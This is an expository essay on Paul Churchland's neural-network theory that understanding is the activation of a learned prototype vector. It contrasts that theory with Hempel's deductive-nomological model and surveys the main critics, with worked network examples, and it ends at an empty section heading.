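# Paul Churchland's prototype-activation account of explanation and understanding

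## Explanation as deduction from laws, and the networks of the 1980s

The prototype-activation account is a theory of what it is to understand why something happens. The philosopher Paul Churchland proposed it in essays of the late 1980s, including "On the Nature of Explanation: A PDP Approach". According to the account, a person understands an event when it triggers a pattern of activity in the brain's neural network that earlier learning has linked to events of that type. The account competes with an older view in the philosophy of science, that explaining an event means deducing it from laws of nature. It uses ideas from parallel distributed processing (the "PDP" of the title), a 1980s research programme that modelled thinking with networks of simple units working at the same time.

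The deductive view starts from the explanation itself, a set of sentences that one person can write down and another can check. Churchland starts from explanatory understanding, the state of a thinker who grasps why or how something is so. A student can memorise a proof without understanding it, and it may also be possible to understand something without being able to put the explanation into sentences.

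### The deductive-nomological model

Two philosophers of science, Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim, gave the older view its standard form. Their *Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (1948) begins with a thermometer plunged into hot water. The mercury drops for a moment before it shoots up. The heat reaches the glass first, so the tube expands and the mercury sinks into the extra room. Then the heat reaches the mercury, which expands far more than glass does, and the column rises.

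This little account contains statements of two kinds. Some describe the particular circumstances: the thermometer is a glass tube partly full of mercury, and it is now in hot water. Others state general laws about how glass and mercury expand and how slowly glass conducts heat. Together they entail that the column will fall and then rise. Hempel and Oppenheim wrote C₁, …, Cₖ for the statements of circumstance, L₁, …, Lᵣ for the laws and E for the sentence describing the event. The C's and L's make up the *explanans*, the part that explains; E is the *explanandum*, the part that needs explaining. A sound explanation has to meet four conditions:

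1. E follows deductively from the explanans.
2. The explanans contains general laws, and the deduction fails without them.
3. Experiment or observation could, at least in principle, test the explanans.
4. The sentences of the explanans are true.

Philosophers call this the deductive-nomological model, from the Greek *nomos*, "law". It covers explanations of laws as well as of single events. For example, Galileo's law of falling bodies follows from Newton's laws of motion and gravitation, together with the mass and radius of the earth. The fourth condition requires the explanans to be true. Hempel and Oppenheim considered requiring only that the evidence strongly support it, but rejected this because an account that later evidence overturned would then have been a correct explanation for a while and stopped being one. They thought it more sensible to say that it had never been a correct explanation.

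The model has much in its favour. It defines explanation clearly, so anyone can check a proposed explanation against the four conditions, regardless of how convincing its proposer finds it. It also ties explanation to prediction. The same derivation explains E if we already know that E has happened, and predicts E if we make it beforehand. An explanation that could not have served as a prediction is therefore incomplete, which rules out many claims that merely sound right. For example, people say that a car overturned because a tyre burst at speed, but nobody could have predicted the accident from the burst tyre alone, since the remark states no law and leaves out most of the relevant circumstances.

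The deductive account of explanation also includes a thin account of understanding. In a 1965 passage reproduced in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Explanation*, Hempel wrote that the deduction shows that, given the laws and the circumstances, the event "was to be expected", and that in this sense it lets us understand why the event occurred.

Hempel and Oppenheim also rejected the view of the nineteenth-century economist and logician W. S. Jevons that every explanation points out a resemblance between facts. Jevons thought some explanations need no laws, as when we explain shooting stars by identifying them with pieces of a comet. Hempel and Oppenheim replied that this identification explains nothing unless we presuppose the laws by which friction produces heat and light. They held that a resemblance is explanatory only if we assume such laws, at least tacitly. Anyone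 who puts recognition of a familiar type at the centre of understanding, as Churchland does, has to answer this objection.

### Valid deductions that explain nothing

The 1948 paper drew little attention at first. Wesley Salmon, in *The First Decade (1948-57)*, knew of only one major critical article from those ten years, published at the very end. Later critics found arguments that meet all four conditions but are not explanations.

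The best-known counterexample to the view that explanation is deduction from laws concerns a flagpole. The pole is ten metres high, and the sun is 45 degrees above the horizon. From these facts and the law that light travels in straight lines, we can deduce that the pole's shadow is ten metres long, and this deduction explains the shadow's length. We can also reverse the deduction and infer the pole's height from the shadow's length, the sun's angle and the same law. The reversed deduction is just as valid and its premises are just as true, but nobody would accept it as an explanation of the pole's height.

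In a second example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia credits to Henry Kyburg (1965), a witch hexes some table salt by touching it with her wand. All hexed salt dissolves in water; this sample is hexed and somebody has put it in water; therefore it dissolves. The generalisation has no exceptions and the deduction uses it, but the hex is irrelevant because salt dissolves in water without it.

The obvious problem is that both arguments leave out causes. The pole causes the shadow, not the reverse, and the wand causes nothing. Hempel could not simply add causation to his conditions, because he considered it an obscure notion that itself needed analysis in terms of laws. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Explanation*, he answered that the model admits many useless explanations, but that which ones are useful is a purely pragmatic question that logic cannot settle.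 This answer is consistent, but it breaks the link between explanation and understanding. Someone who deduces the pole's height from its shadow has shown that the height was to be expected, but still has no idea why the pole is that tall.

The second condition is difficult to apply because it requires a way to tell laws from generalisations that merely happen to be true. Salmon compares the claim that no sphere of gold weighs more than 100,000 kilograms with the same claim about enriched uranium. Even if both are true, only the uranium claim is a matter of law, since the critical mass of enriched uranium is only a few kilograms. The gold claim is true by accident, because someone with enough gold could cast such a sphere. Hempel and Oppenheim required a law to be universal in form and unlimited in scope, to mention no particular object and to use only purely qualitative terms. The model's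 definition is less exact than it first appears, because the gold claim meets these requirements as easily as the uranium claim does if one states the masses in atomic units.

For the question of understanding, though, the most telling case is Michael Scriven's. Your knee hits the desk, the inkwell tips over and the ink stains the carpet. You know why there is a stain, but you have cited no law. Hempel replied that when you say the knock "caused" the spill, you tacitly claim that some law connects knocks of that kind with spills of that kind, so a full deduction lies behind the everyday remark. He may be right, but most people who understand the stain could not state the law, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that many of them lack the idea of a deductively valid argument. It is hard to see how a structure hidden from a person could give that person understanding.

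Three later accounts dominated the discussion by the time Churchland wrote. Salmon came to hold that an explanation traces the causal processes and interactions that lead up to an event. Philip Kitcher held that science explains by deriving as many phenomena as possible from as few patterns of argument as possible. Bas van Fraassen treated an explanation as an answer to a why-question, where the context determines which alternatives the questioner has in mind and what kind of answer is relevant. These accounts cover what a good explanation contains or when people ask for one, but not the state of a person who has grasped it. Churchland turned to neural networks to describe that state.

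### Units, weights and the hidden layer

A network of this kind consists of units, each of which has a level of activity at any moment, usually a number between 0 and 1. Connections run from unit to unit, and each has a weight, a positive or negative number that determines how strongly one unit raises or lowers the activity of another. A unit's input is the sum of the activities of the units that feed it, each multiplied by the weight of its connection. A fixed function then turns this sum into the unit's own level of activity.

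The simplest networks have an input layer connected directly to an output layer. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed that such networks cannot learn certain elementary tasks, such as responding when exactly one of two inputs is on. Networks with a hidden layer between input and output can perform these tasks, but Minsky and Papert doubted that anyone could train them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* recounts that this doubt helped keep the field short of money for more than a decade. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published a training method that works, backpropagation, and in the same year Rumelhart, James McClelland and their colleagues published the two volumes that gave the PDP programme its name.

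Training proceeds by error correction. The modeller starts with small random weights, presents an example and compares each output with the output it should have been. In the basic version of the rule, the change in a weight equals

learning rate × (desired output − actual output) × activity of the sending unit.

If a unit's output should have been 1 but was 0.6, the sending unit's activation was 0.8, and the learning rate is 0.1, the weight between them increases by 0.032. Hidden units have no specified target output, so backpropagation calculates how much each one contributed to the total error at the output and adjusts the weights leading into it accordingly. After thousands of these adjustments, the network may respond correctly to examples that were not in its training set.

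### Mines and rocks

Churchland's favourite illustration was a network that Paul Gorman and Terrence Sejnowski built in 1988 to distinguish two kinds of sonar echo. Its data are still used as a benchmark, and *Sonar, Mines vs. Rocks*, the notes that Scott Fahlman maintained for the collection, describes the experiments. Gorman and Sejnowski used 208 echoes, 111 from a metal cylinder (the "mine") and 97 from rocks of roughly the same shape. They turned each echo into 60 numbers, each giving the energy in one frequency band, and fed these to 60 input units. Two output units stood for cylinder and rock. Between the input and output units they put a hidden layer of 2, 3, 6, 12 or 24 units, or none, and they trained each network with 300 passes through the training echoes.

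They tested the networks in two series. In one, they split the echoes at random, and some splits gave poor results, presumably because an object sounds different from different angles and the training echoes missed some angles. In the other, they therefore balanced the two halves, using 104 echoes for training and 104 for testing. The percentages of correct answers on the test echoes were as follows.

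| Hidden units | Random splits | Balanced split |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77.1 | 73.1 |
| 2 | 81.9 | 85.7 |
| 3 | 82.0 | 87.6 |
| 6 | 83.5 | 89.3 |
| 12 | 84.7 | 90.4 |
| 24 | 84.5 | 89.2 |

The hidden layer raised accuracy on new echoes by up to 17 percentage points on the balanced split. Without it, the network classified only 79.3 per cent of its training echoes correctly, against 99.8 per cent with twelve hidden units. Other comparisons are less favourable to the network. A method with no training, which gives each new echo the label of the most similar echo on file, scored 82.7 per cent. Three trained people scored between 88 and 97 per cent, although they may have heard things in the raw signal that were missing from the 60 numbers given to the network.

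Churchland's account used a smaller network, which Giere (1990) describes in *Implications of the Cognitive Sciences for the Philosophy of Science* as having 13 input units, seven hidden units and two output units. It has 105 connections, compared with 744 in Gorman and Sejnowski's version with twelve hidden units. The simplification doesn't affect the principle, but the accuracy figures come from the original network.

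### Activation space and prototypes

When an echo arrives, each hidden unit takes on some level of activity. The list of these levels is the layer's activation vector, which can be treated as a point in activation space, a space with one dimension for each unit. Two hidden units give a square, and seven give a seven-dimensional space. Training changes the weights, which moves the points until mine echoes mostly fall in one region and rock echoes in another. The prototype vector is the point for a typical member of a category, near the middle of that category's region. Bickle, Mandik and Landreth (2019), adapting a figure of Churchland's in *The Philosophy of Neuroscience*, say it can be either the region's centre point or a small volume within the region.

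In an invented example with two hidden units, the mine prototype is (0.9, 0.2) and the rock prototype is (0.2, 0.8). A new echo produces the activation vector (0.8, 0.3). Its distance from the mine prototype is √(0.1² + 0.1²), or about 0.14, and its distance from the rock prototype is √(0.6² + 0.5²), or about 0.78. The vector is closer to the mine prototype, so the network classifies the echo as a mine.

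The output weights let the network classify an echo by its nearest prototype without measuring these distances. Suppose the connections from the two hidden units to the "mine" output have weights of 0.7 and −0.6, and this output switches on when its input exceeds 0.085. It then switches on for exactly those points that are nearer to the mine prototype than to the rock prototype. The new echo gives 0.7 × 0.8 − 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.38, well over the threshold. The point halfway between the prototypes, (0.55, 0.5), gives 0.085, which equals the threshold.

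The word "prototype" came from psychology. In the 1970s, Eleanor Rosch found that people treat some members of a category as better examples than others, and recognise the better ones faster. People treat a robin, for instance, as a better example of a bird than a penguin. Rosch proposed that people sort things more by their likeness to the best examples than by a definition that every member satisfies, and Churchland (1989) cites her work.

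Hempel's model requires a law as a premise. Giere points out that the trained network contains no encoded statements and performs nothing like logical operations on them, so it has no law to fill that role. The network's learning is spread over all its weights, which stay fixed once training ends, while the activation vector lasts only as long as the echo that produced it.

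## Churchland's proposal: to understand is to activate a prototype

Churchland developed his alternative in two essays. "On the Nature of Theories", which appeared in his 1989 collection and in Savage's *Scientific Theories* (1990), is about what a person acquires in learning a theory. "On the Nature of Explanation", which he first presented at the Jagiellonian University in Krakow, is about how the person uses that learning to make sense of something.

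Churchland begins by objecting to deduction as an account of the psychology of understanding. His objections apply to the idea that a person who understands an event has grasped a deduction. They don't apply to Hempel's model itself, because Hempel meant it as an account of the logic of explanations.

One complaint is that deduction seems too slow to account for how quickly people understand things. A driver sees the car ahead swerve, notices a ball rolling across the road, and understands the swerve at once. Neurons take several milliseconds to respond to one another, so half a second allows perhaps a hundred steps in a row, which is very few for finding the right premises among everything the driver believes and deriving a conclusion from them. McCauley (1993) reports in *Brainwork*, a review of the 1989 collection, that even the most complex scientific cases often become clear all at once.

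People also cannot state the laws they supposedly use, as in Scriven's case of the ink stain. Animals and small children have no sentences to deduce from, yet a cat that sees a mouse run behind a sofa goes to wait at the other end. Churchland took this as evidence that the cat grasps something about its situation, and that human understanding grew out of the same ability. McCauley argues more generally that theories that build all knowledge from sentences cannot show what we have in common with infants and other species.

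A defender of deduction can answer that the brain deduces unconsciously, perhaps performing many steps at once. The complaints do not refute this answer, but they make it reasonable to look for another mechanism. The rest of Churchland's case depends on the mechanism he proposed.

### From a tail to a rat

Churchland's central thesis is that a creature understands why something is so when its well-trained neural network activates the right prototype vector. Fujiwara (2022), in *チャーチランドの神経計算論的理論観* ("Churchland's neurocomputational view of theories"), quotes this thesis with a plainer gloss, which says that to understand a puzzling case is to take it as an instance of a general type that the creature already represents in a detailed and well-informed way.

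Suppose you see what looks like a piece of string sticking out of a bush, then look again and see that it is a rat's tail. You can see only the tail, but you now expect whiskers, teeth and four feet behind the leaves, and you expect the animal to run if you step closer. You also know why the "string" twitched. In Churchland's account, the visual input from the tail has passed through your brain's trained connections and produced roughly the pattern of activity that seeing a whole rat would have produced.

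A small invented network illustrates how some of a thing's features can activate the same prototype as all of them. It has five input units, three for features of rats (bare tail, whiskers, gnawing teeth) and two for features of rope (frayed end, twisted strands). Each rat feature has a connection of weight 6 to the first hidden unit and −6 to the second, and each rope feature has the reverse. A hidden unit adds up its weighted inputs, subtracts 3, and turns the result *x* into an activity of 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). A whole rat produces a hidden-layer activation vector of about (1, 0), the rat prototype, and a whole rope produces about (0, 1).

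When only the tail input is on, the first hidden unit receives 6 − 3 = 3, giving an activity of 0.95, and the second receives −6 − 3 = −9, giving practically zero. The vector (0.95, 0) is very close to the rat prototype. If an output unit for whiskers has weights of 8 and −8 from the two hidden units and subtracts 4, its activity is 0.97, compared with 0.98 when the whole rat is in view. The network responds as if whiskers were present, although the input unit for whiskers is off.

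The extra information comes from the weights, which were shaped by training on many whole rats. The amount would be far larger in a brain. According to McCauley, Churchland estimated that a typical prototype vector holds information on at least 10⁸ elements, which fits a brain of about 10¹¹ neurons divided into a thousand specialised populations. This is far more information than a sentence, or any list of premises someone could write down, can hold.

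The match need not be exact. Fujiwara notes that in Churchland's later work any vector in the region around the prototype is close enough, with unusual cases nearer the edge, and that a creature may never meet an example that falls exactly on the prototype. This makes the mechanism more tolerant than deduction. A network with part of its input missing, or some of its connections damaged, usually still gets close to the right answer, whereas a deduction with a missing premise yields nothing.

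Churchland's second case is closer to science. Through a telescope, Jupiter shows light and dark bands parallel to its equator. These are a mystery to someone who takes the planet for a solid ball, but they make sense once that person comes to see it as a rotating fluid body, because spinning fluids tend to draw out into such bands. The person also forms new expectations, for instance that the planet will bulge at its equator and that the bands will drift past one another, and both are correct. Hardly anyone who gains this understanding could derive the bands from the equations of fluid motion.

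Hempel and Oppenheim's reply to Jevons, that an identification explains nothing without laws behind it, seems to apply here. Churchland can agree that identification alone is not enough. A person who has only learned to say "rotating fluid body" has a label but no expectations about how such bodies behave. In Churchland's account, the missing knowledge is in the weights. The remaining disagreement is whether knowledge in that form is tacit knowledge of laws, as Hempel would have said, or something that replaces them.

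### Perception, explanation and abduction

On this account, understanding differs very little from seeing. The network that recognises a rat and the network that understands Jupiter's bands both turn an incomplete input into a prototype vector. Churchland himself called explanatory understanding and perceptual recognition "essentially the same kind of computational achievement". McCauley gives an example from biology. Once biologists recognise some squiggles under a microscope as mitochondrial DNA, they understand, without a separate process of explaining, why the squiggles play no central part in meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm.

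Churchland also treats abduction, the inference from an observation to the hypothesis that would best explain it, as prototype activation. In the example of the tail in the bush, the weights map the input to one prototype, and having that prototype active is both accepting the hypothesis "rat" and understanding the twitch. The thinker does not collect possible hypotheses, work out how well each would explain the observation, and accept the best, as philosophers usually describe abduction. *Harper's Fishing Nets*, a 2015 review of *Plato's Camera* on the forum LessWrong, notes that Churchland still used this completion of partial inputs as his example of primitive abduction in 2012.

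The proposal is attractive because it describes three abilities with one mechanism that animals could share. It fits quick abductions better than slow ones. A doctor with an unusual patient may compare four diagnoses over a week, ordering tests to distinguish them. Churchland can treat this as a series of activations, in which each new result changes the input until the network settles on one prototype. But something then has to keep the rejected diagnoses under consideration and choose the next test, and a single pass through a network does neither. Churchland did not deny that people sometimes reason from laws, but he thought deduction was one way to reach the activation that constitutes understanding.

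### Kinds of prototype

"Because the pipe froze" and "because she wanted to catch the train" both answer a why-question, but they seem to have little else in common, and philosophers have often given each type of explanation its own theory. Churchland held that the process of activation is the same in every case, and that explanations differ because the prototypes represent different sorts of thing.

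Property-cluster prototypes, the simplest kind, represent features that usually occur together. They support explanations such as "the animal in the bush has whiskers because it is a rat." Etiological prototypes represent typical sequences of events and support causal explanations. For example, a householder who knows that water can freeze in a pipe, expand and split it understands why there is a puddle on the floor. Practical prototypes represent a means and the end it serves, and support functional explanations. For example, a saucepan has a wooden handle so that the cook can lift it while it is hot.

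Two further kinds concern people. Motivational prototypes represent typical combinations of desire, belief and action. They cover what philosophers call intentional explanation, such as saying that she ran because she wanted to catch the train and thought it was about to leave. Social-interaction prototypes represent things like promises, thefts and fair exchanges, and let us understand why an action was wrong, for example because it broke a promise. Churchland's bibliography includes Roger Schank and Robert Abelson's 1977 book on "scripts", which are stored sequences of typical events, such as a meal in a restaurant. The book had already given artificial-intelligence researchers a similar idea, expressed in symbols and rules.

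Superordinate prototypes have narrower types as their instances, so they suit cases where what needs explaining is itself general, as in many cases from mathematics. For example, one can understand why the sum of the first *n* odd numbers is always *n*² by seeing each odd number as an L-shaped border that turns a square of dots into the next larger square. Reductive explanation, which uses a more basic theory to account for the facts of another, can work in the same way. Someone who learns that the heat of a gas is the motion of its molecules comes to see warming, pressure and expansion as instances of one general type, particles in motion.

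On Churchland's account, reducing heat to motion gives a person more information about heat, because explaining heat means activating a further prototype with its own store of detail. Critics often complain that reduction instead impoverishes its subject, so that heat becomes "nothing but" motion. McCauley counts the added information among the account's gains. He adds that the account supplies a psychological mechanism for a view Churchland had held since 1979, that a reduction succeeds when the more basic theory contains an "equipotent image" of the older one, a counterpart that can explain the same things.

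The list of kinds shows that the account can describe very different explanations in one vocabulary, but it is weaker evidence that these explanations share a mechanism. The sonar network had only property clusters to learn, and Churchland had no comparable trained network for promises or proofs.

### What makes one activation better than another

People often feel that they understand something when they do not. An account that equated understanding with the activation of just any prototype would have to count the believer in demons as understanding disease. Churchland therefore added standards for good understanding, and McCauley quotes the passage in which he listed them:

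1. The prototype is a rich portrait of the general type in question.
2. The input warrants it strongly, which means that the input is not ambiguous.
3. It is correct, relative to the other prototypes currently available.
4. It belongs to the most unified cognitive configuration possible.

Richness matters because a more detailed prototype brings more expectations. In the invented network, an ambiguous input, a bare tail with a frayed end, gives each hidden unit a net input of 6 − 6 − 3 = −3 and an activity of about 0.05. The vector is then far from both prototypes, and the whisker output falls to 0.02.

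Hempel and Oppenheim require a correct explanation to be true, but Churchland judges a prototype only against its available rivals. The debate over burning in the 1780s fits this standard. Richard Kirwan defended Georg Stahl's theory that burning bodies give off a substance called phlogiston. Antoine Lavoisier, who held that they take up oxygen, answered the French translation of Kirwan's book chapter by chapter, and Kirwan soon changed sides. McCauley uses the episode to show that a scientist can be fluent in two rival theories at once. In Churchland's terms, Lavoisier had both prototypes of burning and could compare how well they worked.

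Most of us would say that a phlogiston chemist of 1750 misunderstood burning, however good the theory was for its time. A purely comparative standard makes that hard to say. Churchland accepted something like this consequence. He doubted that truth is the main aim of cognition, and measured the quality of knowledge by how well a creature continues to perform.

Churchland had a new argument for the standard of unity. Philosophers have long preferred simple, unified theories without being able to say why simplicity should be more than a matter of taste. Churchland pointed out that a network with more hidden units than it needs can handle the training examples piecemeal, in effect giving each awkward case its own small region. It then scores very well on the training examples but badly on new ones. A network with fewer hidden units cannot do this, so it has to find features that many examples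 share, which new examples are likely to have too. On this argument, simplicity is valuable because it helps a network generalise. McCauley finds the argument impressive, partly because nobody had expected evidence on this question to come from neural networks.

The evidence for this argument is limited. When Gorman and Sejnowski doubled the hidden units in their sonar network from twelve to twenty-four, its accuracy on new echoes barely fell. Machine-learning researchers have since found that very large networks, with far more weights than training examples, often generalise better than smaller ones. A common suggestion is that the training procedure favours simple solutions even when complicated ones are available. If so, Churchland may have been right that simple solutions generalise but wrong that a shortage of units produces them. Extending his argument from networks to scientific theories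 would also need further support, since a theory that is short on paper need not correspond to a simple arrangement in anyone's brain.

### Huygens and light

Training changes a network's weights gradually, but scientists sometimes change their minds quickly and completely. This seems to be a problem for any theory that treats scientific knowledge as the product of training. McCauley finds four possible answers in Churchland. The first is that synapses, the connections between neurons, can sometimes change fast. The second is that small changes in weights can produce large changes in how a network divides its activation space. The third, which Churchland was reluctant to rely on, is that historians may have exaggerated how sudden scientific revolutions were. The fourth, which he preferred, is conceptual redeployment, in which a person applies a prototype learned in one domain to another with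 little or no new training. He thought it would account for most of the conceptual revolutions in the history of science.

His example is Christiaan Huygens, the seventeenth-century Dutch physicist who argued that light is a wave. Huygens already knew much about waves in water and air. Once he thought of light as something similar, he could expect it to spread out from its source in spheres, take time to travel, and bounce off surfaces. He could also see why two beams cross without disturbing each other, as two voices do across a room. But sound vibrates along its direction of travel, and Huygens wrongly assumed that light does too, so he could not explain some of what he saw through crystals of Iceland spar. Augustin Fresnel explained these observations in the 1820s by supposing that light vibrates from side to side.

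Context affects which prototype is activated. A layer in the brain receives signals from the senses and from other parts of the brain, and both affect its activation vector. In the invented network, suppose that the tail is in deep shadow and its input unit reaches only 0.4. The first hidden unit then has an activity of 0.35, which is inconclusive. If another part of the brain has registered gnawed grain sacks nearby and adds 3 to the unit's input, its activity rises to 0.92 without any change in the weights. According to Churchland, Huygens looked at familiar facts about light in "a new cognitive context, one supplied largely by himself", and they activated the region that he had previously used for waves.

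McCauley objects that this describes Huygens's achievement but not how he managed it. It leaves unexplained where the new context came from and how Huygens noticed that light resembled sound rather than any of the other things he knew about. In the case of the rat, the gnawed sacks were visible and past experience had linked them to rats, but nothing comparable had linked light to waves. McCauley also sees a technical problem. If some of the context arrives as part of the input, the network must somehow separate the thing to be understood from its setting. It can avoid this only if all the context comes from elsewhere in the brain, and then we still need to explain what made the rest of the brain send it.

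The objection is strong because Churchland relies so heavily on redeployment. His account explains why things made sense to Huygens once he thought of waves, and why Huygens's readers could follow him so quickly. But the account offers little explanation of how he came to think of waves beyond the word "context".

### Theories and causal processes in *Plato's Camera*

The 1989 essays left some doubt about what a theory is. In "On the Nature of Theories" Churchland located a person's knowledge in the weights, since the weights determine how the person learns from new experience. Elsewhere in the same book he observed that people behave alike because their activation spaces have similar divisions, even when their weights are quite different. Two astronomers with the same theory surely have different synapses, so their shared theory cannot consist of the weights alone.

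In *Plato's Camera* (2012), Churchland settled on the view that a theory is a "sculpted activation-space", one that learning has shaped so that its prototypes stand at certain distances from one another. He compared such a space to a map: a prototype represents a particular category because of where it lies among the other prototypes, just as a dot on a road map represents a particular town because of where it lies in relation to the other dots and lines. People have many of these maps, for faces, voices, musical instruments and animals. Astronomers before and after Copernicus had different maps of the heavens. Fujiwara adds that, since Churchland allowed two spaces with different dimensions to count as the same theory, it is more accurate to say that a space embodies a theory than that it is one.

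Churchland also used the comparison with maps to redefine reduction. In his definition, one theory reduces to another when the arrangement of its prototypes approximately matches the arrangement in some part of the other theory's space, as a street plan of one city matches part of a national atlas. He recast redeployment as second-level learning, in which the brain finds that a good map of one domain also fits another.

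The book's treatment of causes fills a gap in the earlier account. A single vector is a snapshot, whereas a cause and its effect happen one after the other. Churchland turned to recurrent networks, in which some connections carry a layer's activity back to the same layer. The layer's next activation vector then depends on its present one as well as on the new input:

**a**(t + 1) = f(W**a**(t) + U**x**(t))

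Here **a** is the layer's activation vector, **x** is the input, W and U are the two sets of weights, and f is the function that turns each unit's total input into its activity. The vector moves through activation space step by step, tracing a trajectory. With training, the network comes to follow similar trajectories for similar processes, and Churchland took such a learned trajectory to represent a prototypical causal process, for example a collision between two bodies. Once the layer starts along the trajectory, it continues to the end, which is how, in his view, we foresee what a falling glass is about to do. As *Harper's Fishing Nets* recounts, he also suggested that networks of this kind may have evolved first to regulate repeating bodily processes, and that animals later used them to follow events in the world.

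A trajectory has a direction, which a valid deduction lacks, so the 2012 version can at least represent the difference between a pole's casting a shadow and a shadow's being cast by a pole. *Harper's Fishing Nets* doubts that this amounts to causal reasoning, if causal reasoning includes working out what would happen if someone intervened. In Hempel and Oppenheim's thermometer example, a person who has often plunged a thermometer into hot water will have learned that the mercury dips and then climbs, and will expect the dip every time. That person could not use the learned sequence to work out what would happen if the tube were made of a material that does not expand, because the sequence contains the mercury's movements and nothing about the glass. To answer, the person would need a trajectory that includes the heat reaching the glass before the mercury, and the ability to change one part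 of it while leaving the rest alone.

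## How philosophers of science replied

Philosophers of science who wanted their field to draw on psychology welcomed Churchland's account. Giere valued it as a mechanism for Thomas Kuhn's 1962 idea that scientists learn less from laws than from exemplars, the solved problems that a scientific community treats as models. A student who has mastered the pendulum, for example, may come to see a ball rolling back and forth in a bowl as the same problem. Neural networks are good at recognising that a new case is similar to an old one, and Giere thought Churchland's insight here was exciting and fundamentally correct.

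McCauley, who ranked Churchland among the most creative philosophers of the day, liked the account's treatment of similarity. Psychologists and philosophers had found it hard to say what makes two things similar. Churchland could define similarity by the distance between the two things' activation vectors, because training determines which features affect that distance.

Both reviewers also had doubts, and other philosophers had more. William Lycan wrote a chapter on the account of explanation for a 1996 collection on the Churchlands' work. In the same book, William Bechtel's *What should a connectionist philosophy of science look like?* discussed Churchland's claim that neural networks should change the philosophy of science as much as they had changed the philosophy of mind. Churchland replied to both chapters.

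### Explanations in the world

Carl Craver (2014), in *The Ontic Account of Scientific Explanation*, objects that a theory of what happens in people's heads cannot be a theory of scientific explanation. He begins with how we use the word "explain". A lecturer explains the action potential, the electrical pulse that travels along a neuron, to a class. Textbook equations explain it too, and so, in a slightly strained sense, does the lecturer's mental model. But we also say that the flow of sodium and potassium ions across the neuron's membrane explains the pulse. The ions don't represent or communicate anything, and they would be responsible for the pulse even if nobody ever found out. Craver calls this last use the ontic sense of the word, from the Greek for "being".

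He considers the ontic sense basic because the other uses must be judged by it. Suppose the lecturer teaches that black holes inside the cell produce the pulse. The students learn this model, recall it when they think of neurons and repeat it in the exam. They think they understand the pulse, but they do not, because ions produce it, not black holes.

A true description isn't necessarily an explanation either. Snell's law correctly describes how light bends when it passes from air into water, but it doesn't explain why light bends. In 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published equations that accurately describe how a neuron's membrane lets more or fewer ions through as the voltage changes. They acknowledged that the equations didn't explain how the membrane does this. The explanation came later, when scientists discovered channels in the membrane that open and close with the voltage.

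Craver objects to Churchland's account because the brain does nearly everything with activation vectors, including maintaining posture, moving the eyes and releasing hormones. These processes do not amount to understanding, so the activation of a prototype cannot be what sets understanding apart. A defender could add that the prototype has to represent causes, mechanisms or laws. Craver replies that this requirement, rather than prototype activation, would then distinguish understanding, and that it concerns the world rather than the network. He makes much the same complaint about Hempel, and he allows that Churchland's account may be a good psychology of understanding.

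According to Craver, Churchland said early in his essay that he was not interested in the norms of explanation, which partly protects him from this objection. But the same essay later lists standards for good understanding, which McCauley takes as a sign that Churchland accepted "explanation" as an evaluative term. The black-hole model fails those standards, but only because a better prototype is available, whereas Craver thinks the model would be just as bad if nobody had ever thought of ions.

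The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests a bolder defence, that there is no such thing as explanation in general, only explanation in particular cognitive systems. Craver's demand for a single standard would then be misguided, but it would also be difficult to say what is wrong with the students' understanding of black holes.

Some of this dispute is about the word "explanation". Bechtel and Adele Abrahamsen, in *Explanation* (2005), agree with Craver that biologists mostly explain by describing mechanisms, but deny that a mechanism explains anything by itself, since hearts pumped blood long before anyone explained how. On their view, people do the explaining, using representations that may be wrong. Craver can grant all this for three of his four uses of the word. The disagreement over standards is smaller than it looks, because Bechtel and Abrahamsen also hold that a correct model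 accurately describes the real mechanism. One can therefore agree with Churchland about where explanations are and with Craver about what makes them good. This seems the most defensible position, although it requires a prototype to do more than beat its available rivals.

### Sentences and diagrams

Craver gives a further reason not to model scientific explanation on a single mind. He cites experiments by Mary Hegarty in which even simple machines with more than a handful of parts overwhelmed people. Scientists use computer simulations, diagrams and databases to deal with far larger systems, and it would be odd to say that a phenomenon has no explanation because no single person can keep all of it in mind.

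Giere had raised a related objection in 1990, against Churchland's early view that a scientist's theory is the set of weights in the scientist's brain. He compared this to studying music through the synapses of composers and listeners, which would leave out musical works and styles of performance. He added that scientists also keep their theories in graphs, diagrams, written words and equations, and that even Kuhn's exemplars might be spread over many brains and pieces of paper. Giere proposed a more modest role for neuroscience, which he found in Churchland's own book. On this proposal, a theory of knowledge must describe something that a human brain could carry out, but it need not treat scientific theories as sets of weights.

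Bechtel and Abrahamsen describe how these external representations work in biology. Cells use oxygen to make ATP, the molecule that stores energy from food, and make at most three ATP molecules for each oxygen consumed. This limit, which one could call a law, is itself what needs explaining. It holds because the step that makes ATP occurs three times in the chain of reactions that ends in water. A diagram shows such a chain better than a paragraph does, because the reader can see at once which operations happen side by side and which feed into others. Bechtel and Abrahamsen observe that many biologists read the abstract of a paper and then go straight to the figures.

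One of their examples is Christian de Duve's discovery of the lysosome, a compartment inside the cell. After an experiment on a liver enzyme failed unexpectedly, de Duve remembered published diagrams showing cell granules clumping together in acid, and concluded that the enzyme was probably attached to a similar structure. Churchland could argue that this case fits his account, since the diagrams were already in de Duve's memory and a puzzling result activated them. He would have more trouble with a chart of a hundred reactions that a biochemist has to keep consulting.

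In *Contrary Views*, a sceptical review of a later collection of the Churchlands' essays, Nick Chater (2000) suspected that the brain itself may need sentence-like structures. A computer is a network of transistors, but explaining what it is doing requires describing its programs and data. Similarly, a brain made of neurons might, at a higher level of description, be working with propositions. Chater supported this with problems that general-purpose networks could not solve, such as getting from the sound of speech to its meaning, or from a picture to a description of the scene. Networks now handle both, so these examples no longer support his case. His argument about levels still holds, because we cannot tell from a network's success whether it has developed something like propositions.

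Chater also complained that there was "not even the ghost of a theory of meaning" for activation vectors. This matters for explanation because Churchland wants a good prototype to be a rich portrait of its type. Without a theory of meaning, it is hard to say why a vector is a detailed picture of rats and not merely a step toward the output "rat".

Churchland never denied that people use language. He argued, in McCauley's summary, that knowledge in the form of sentences is a small and unusual part of what we know. His later work gives public symbols a larger role. *Plato's Camera* adds a third level of learning, in which language and other cultural institutions guide what individual brains learn and preserve the results for the next generation. This brings him much closer to Giere's view. It also means that the activation of a prototype in one person's brain is only part of how a science explains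 things.

### Recognising a disease without explaining it

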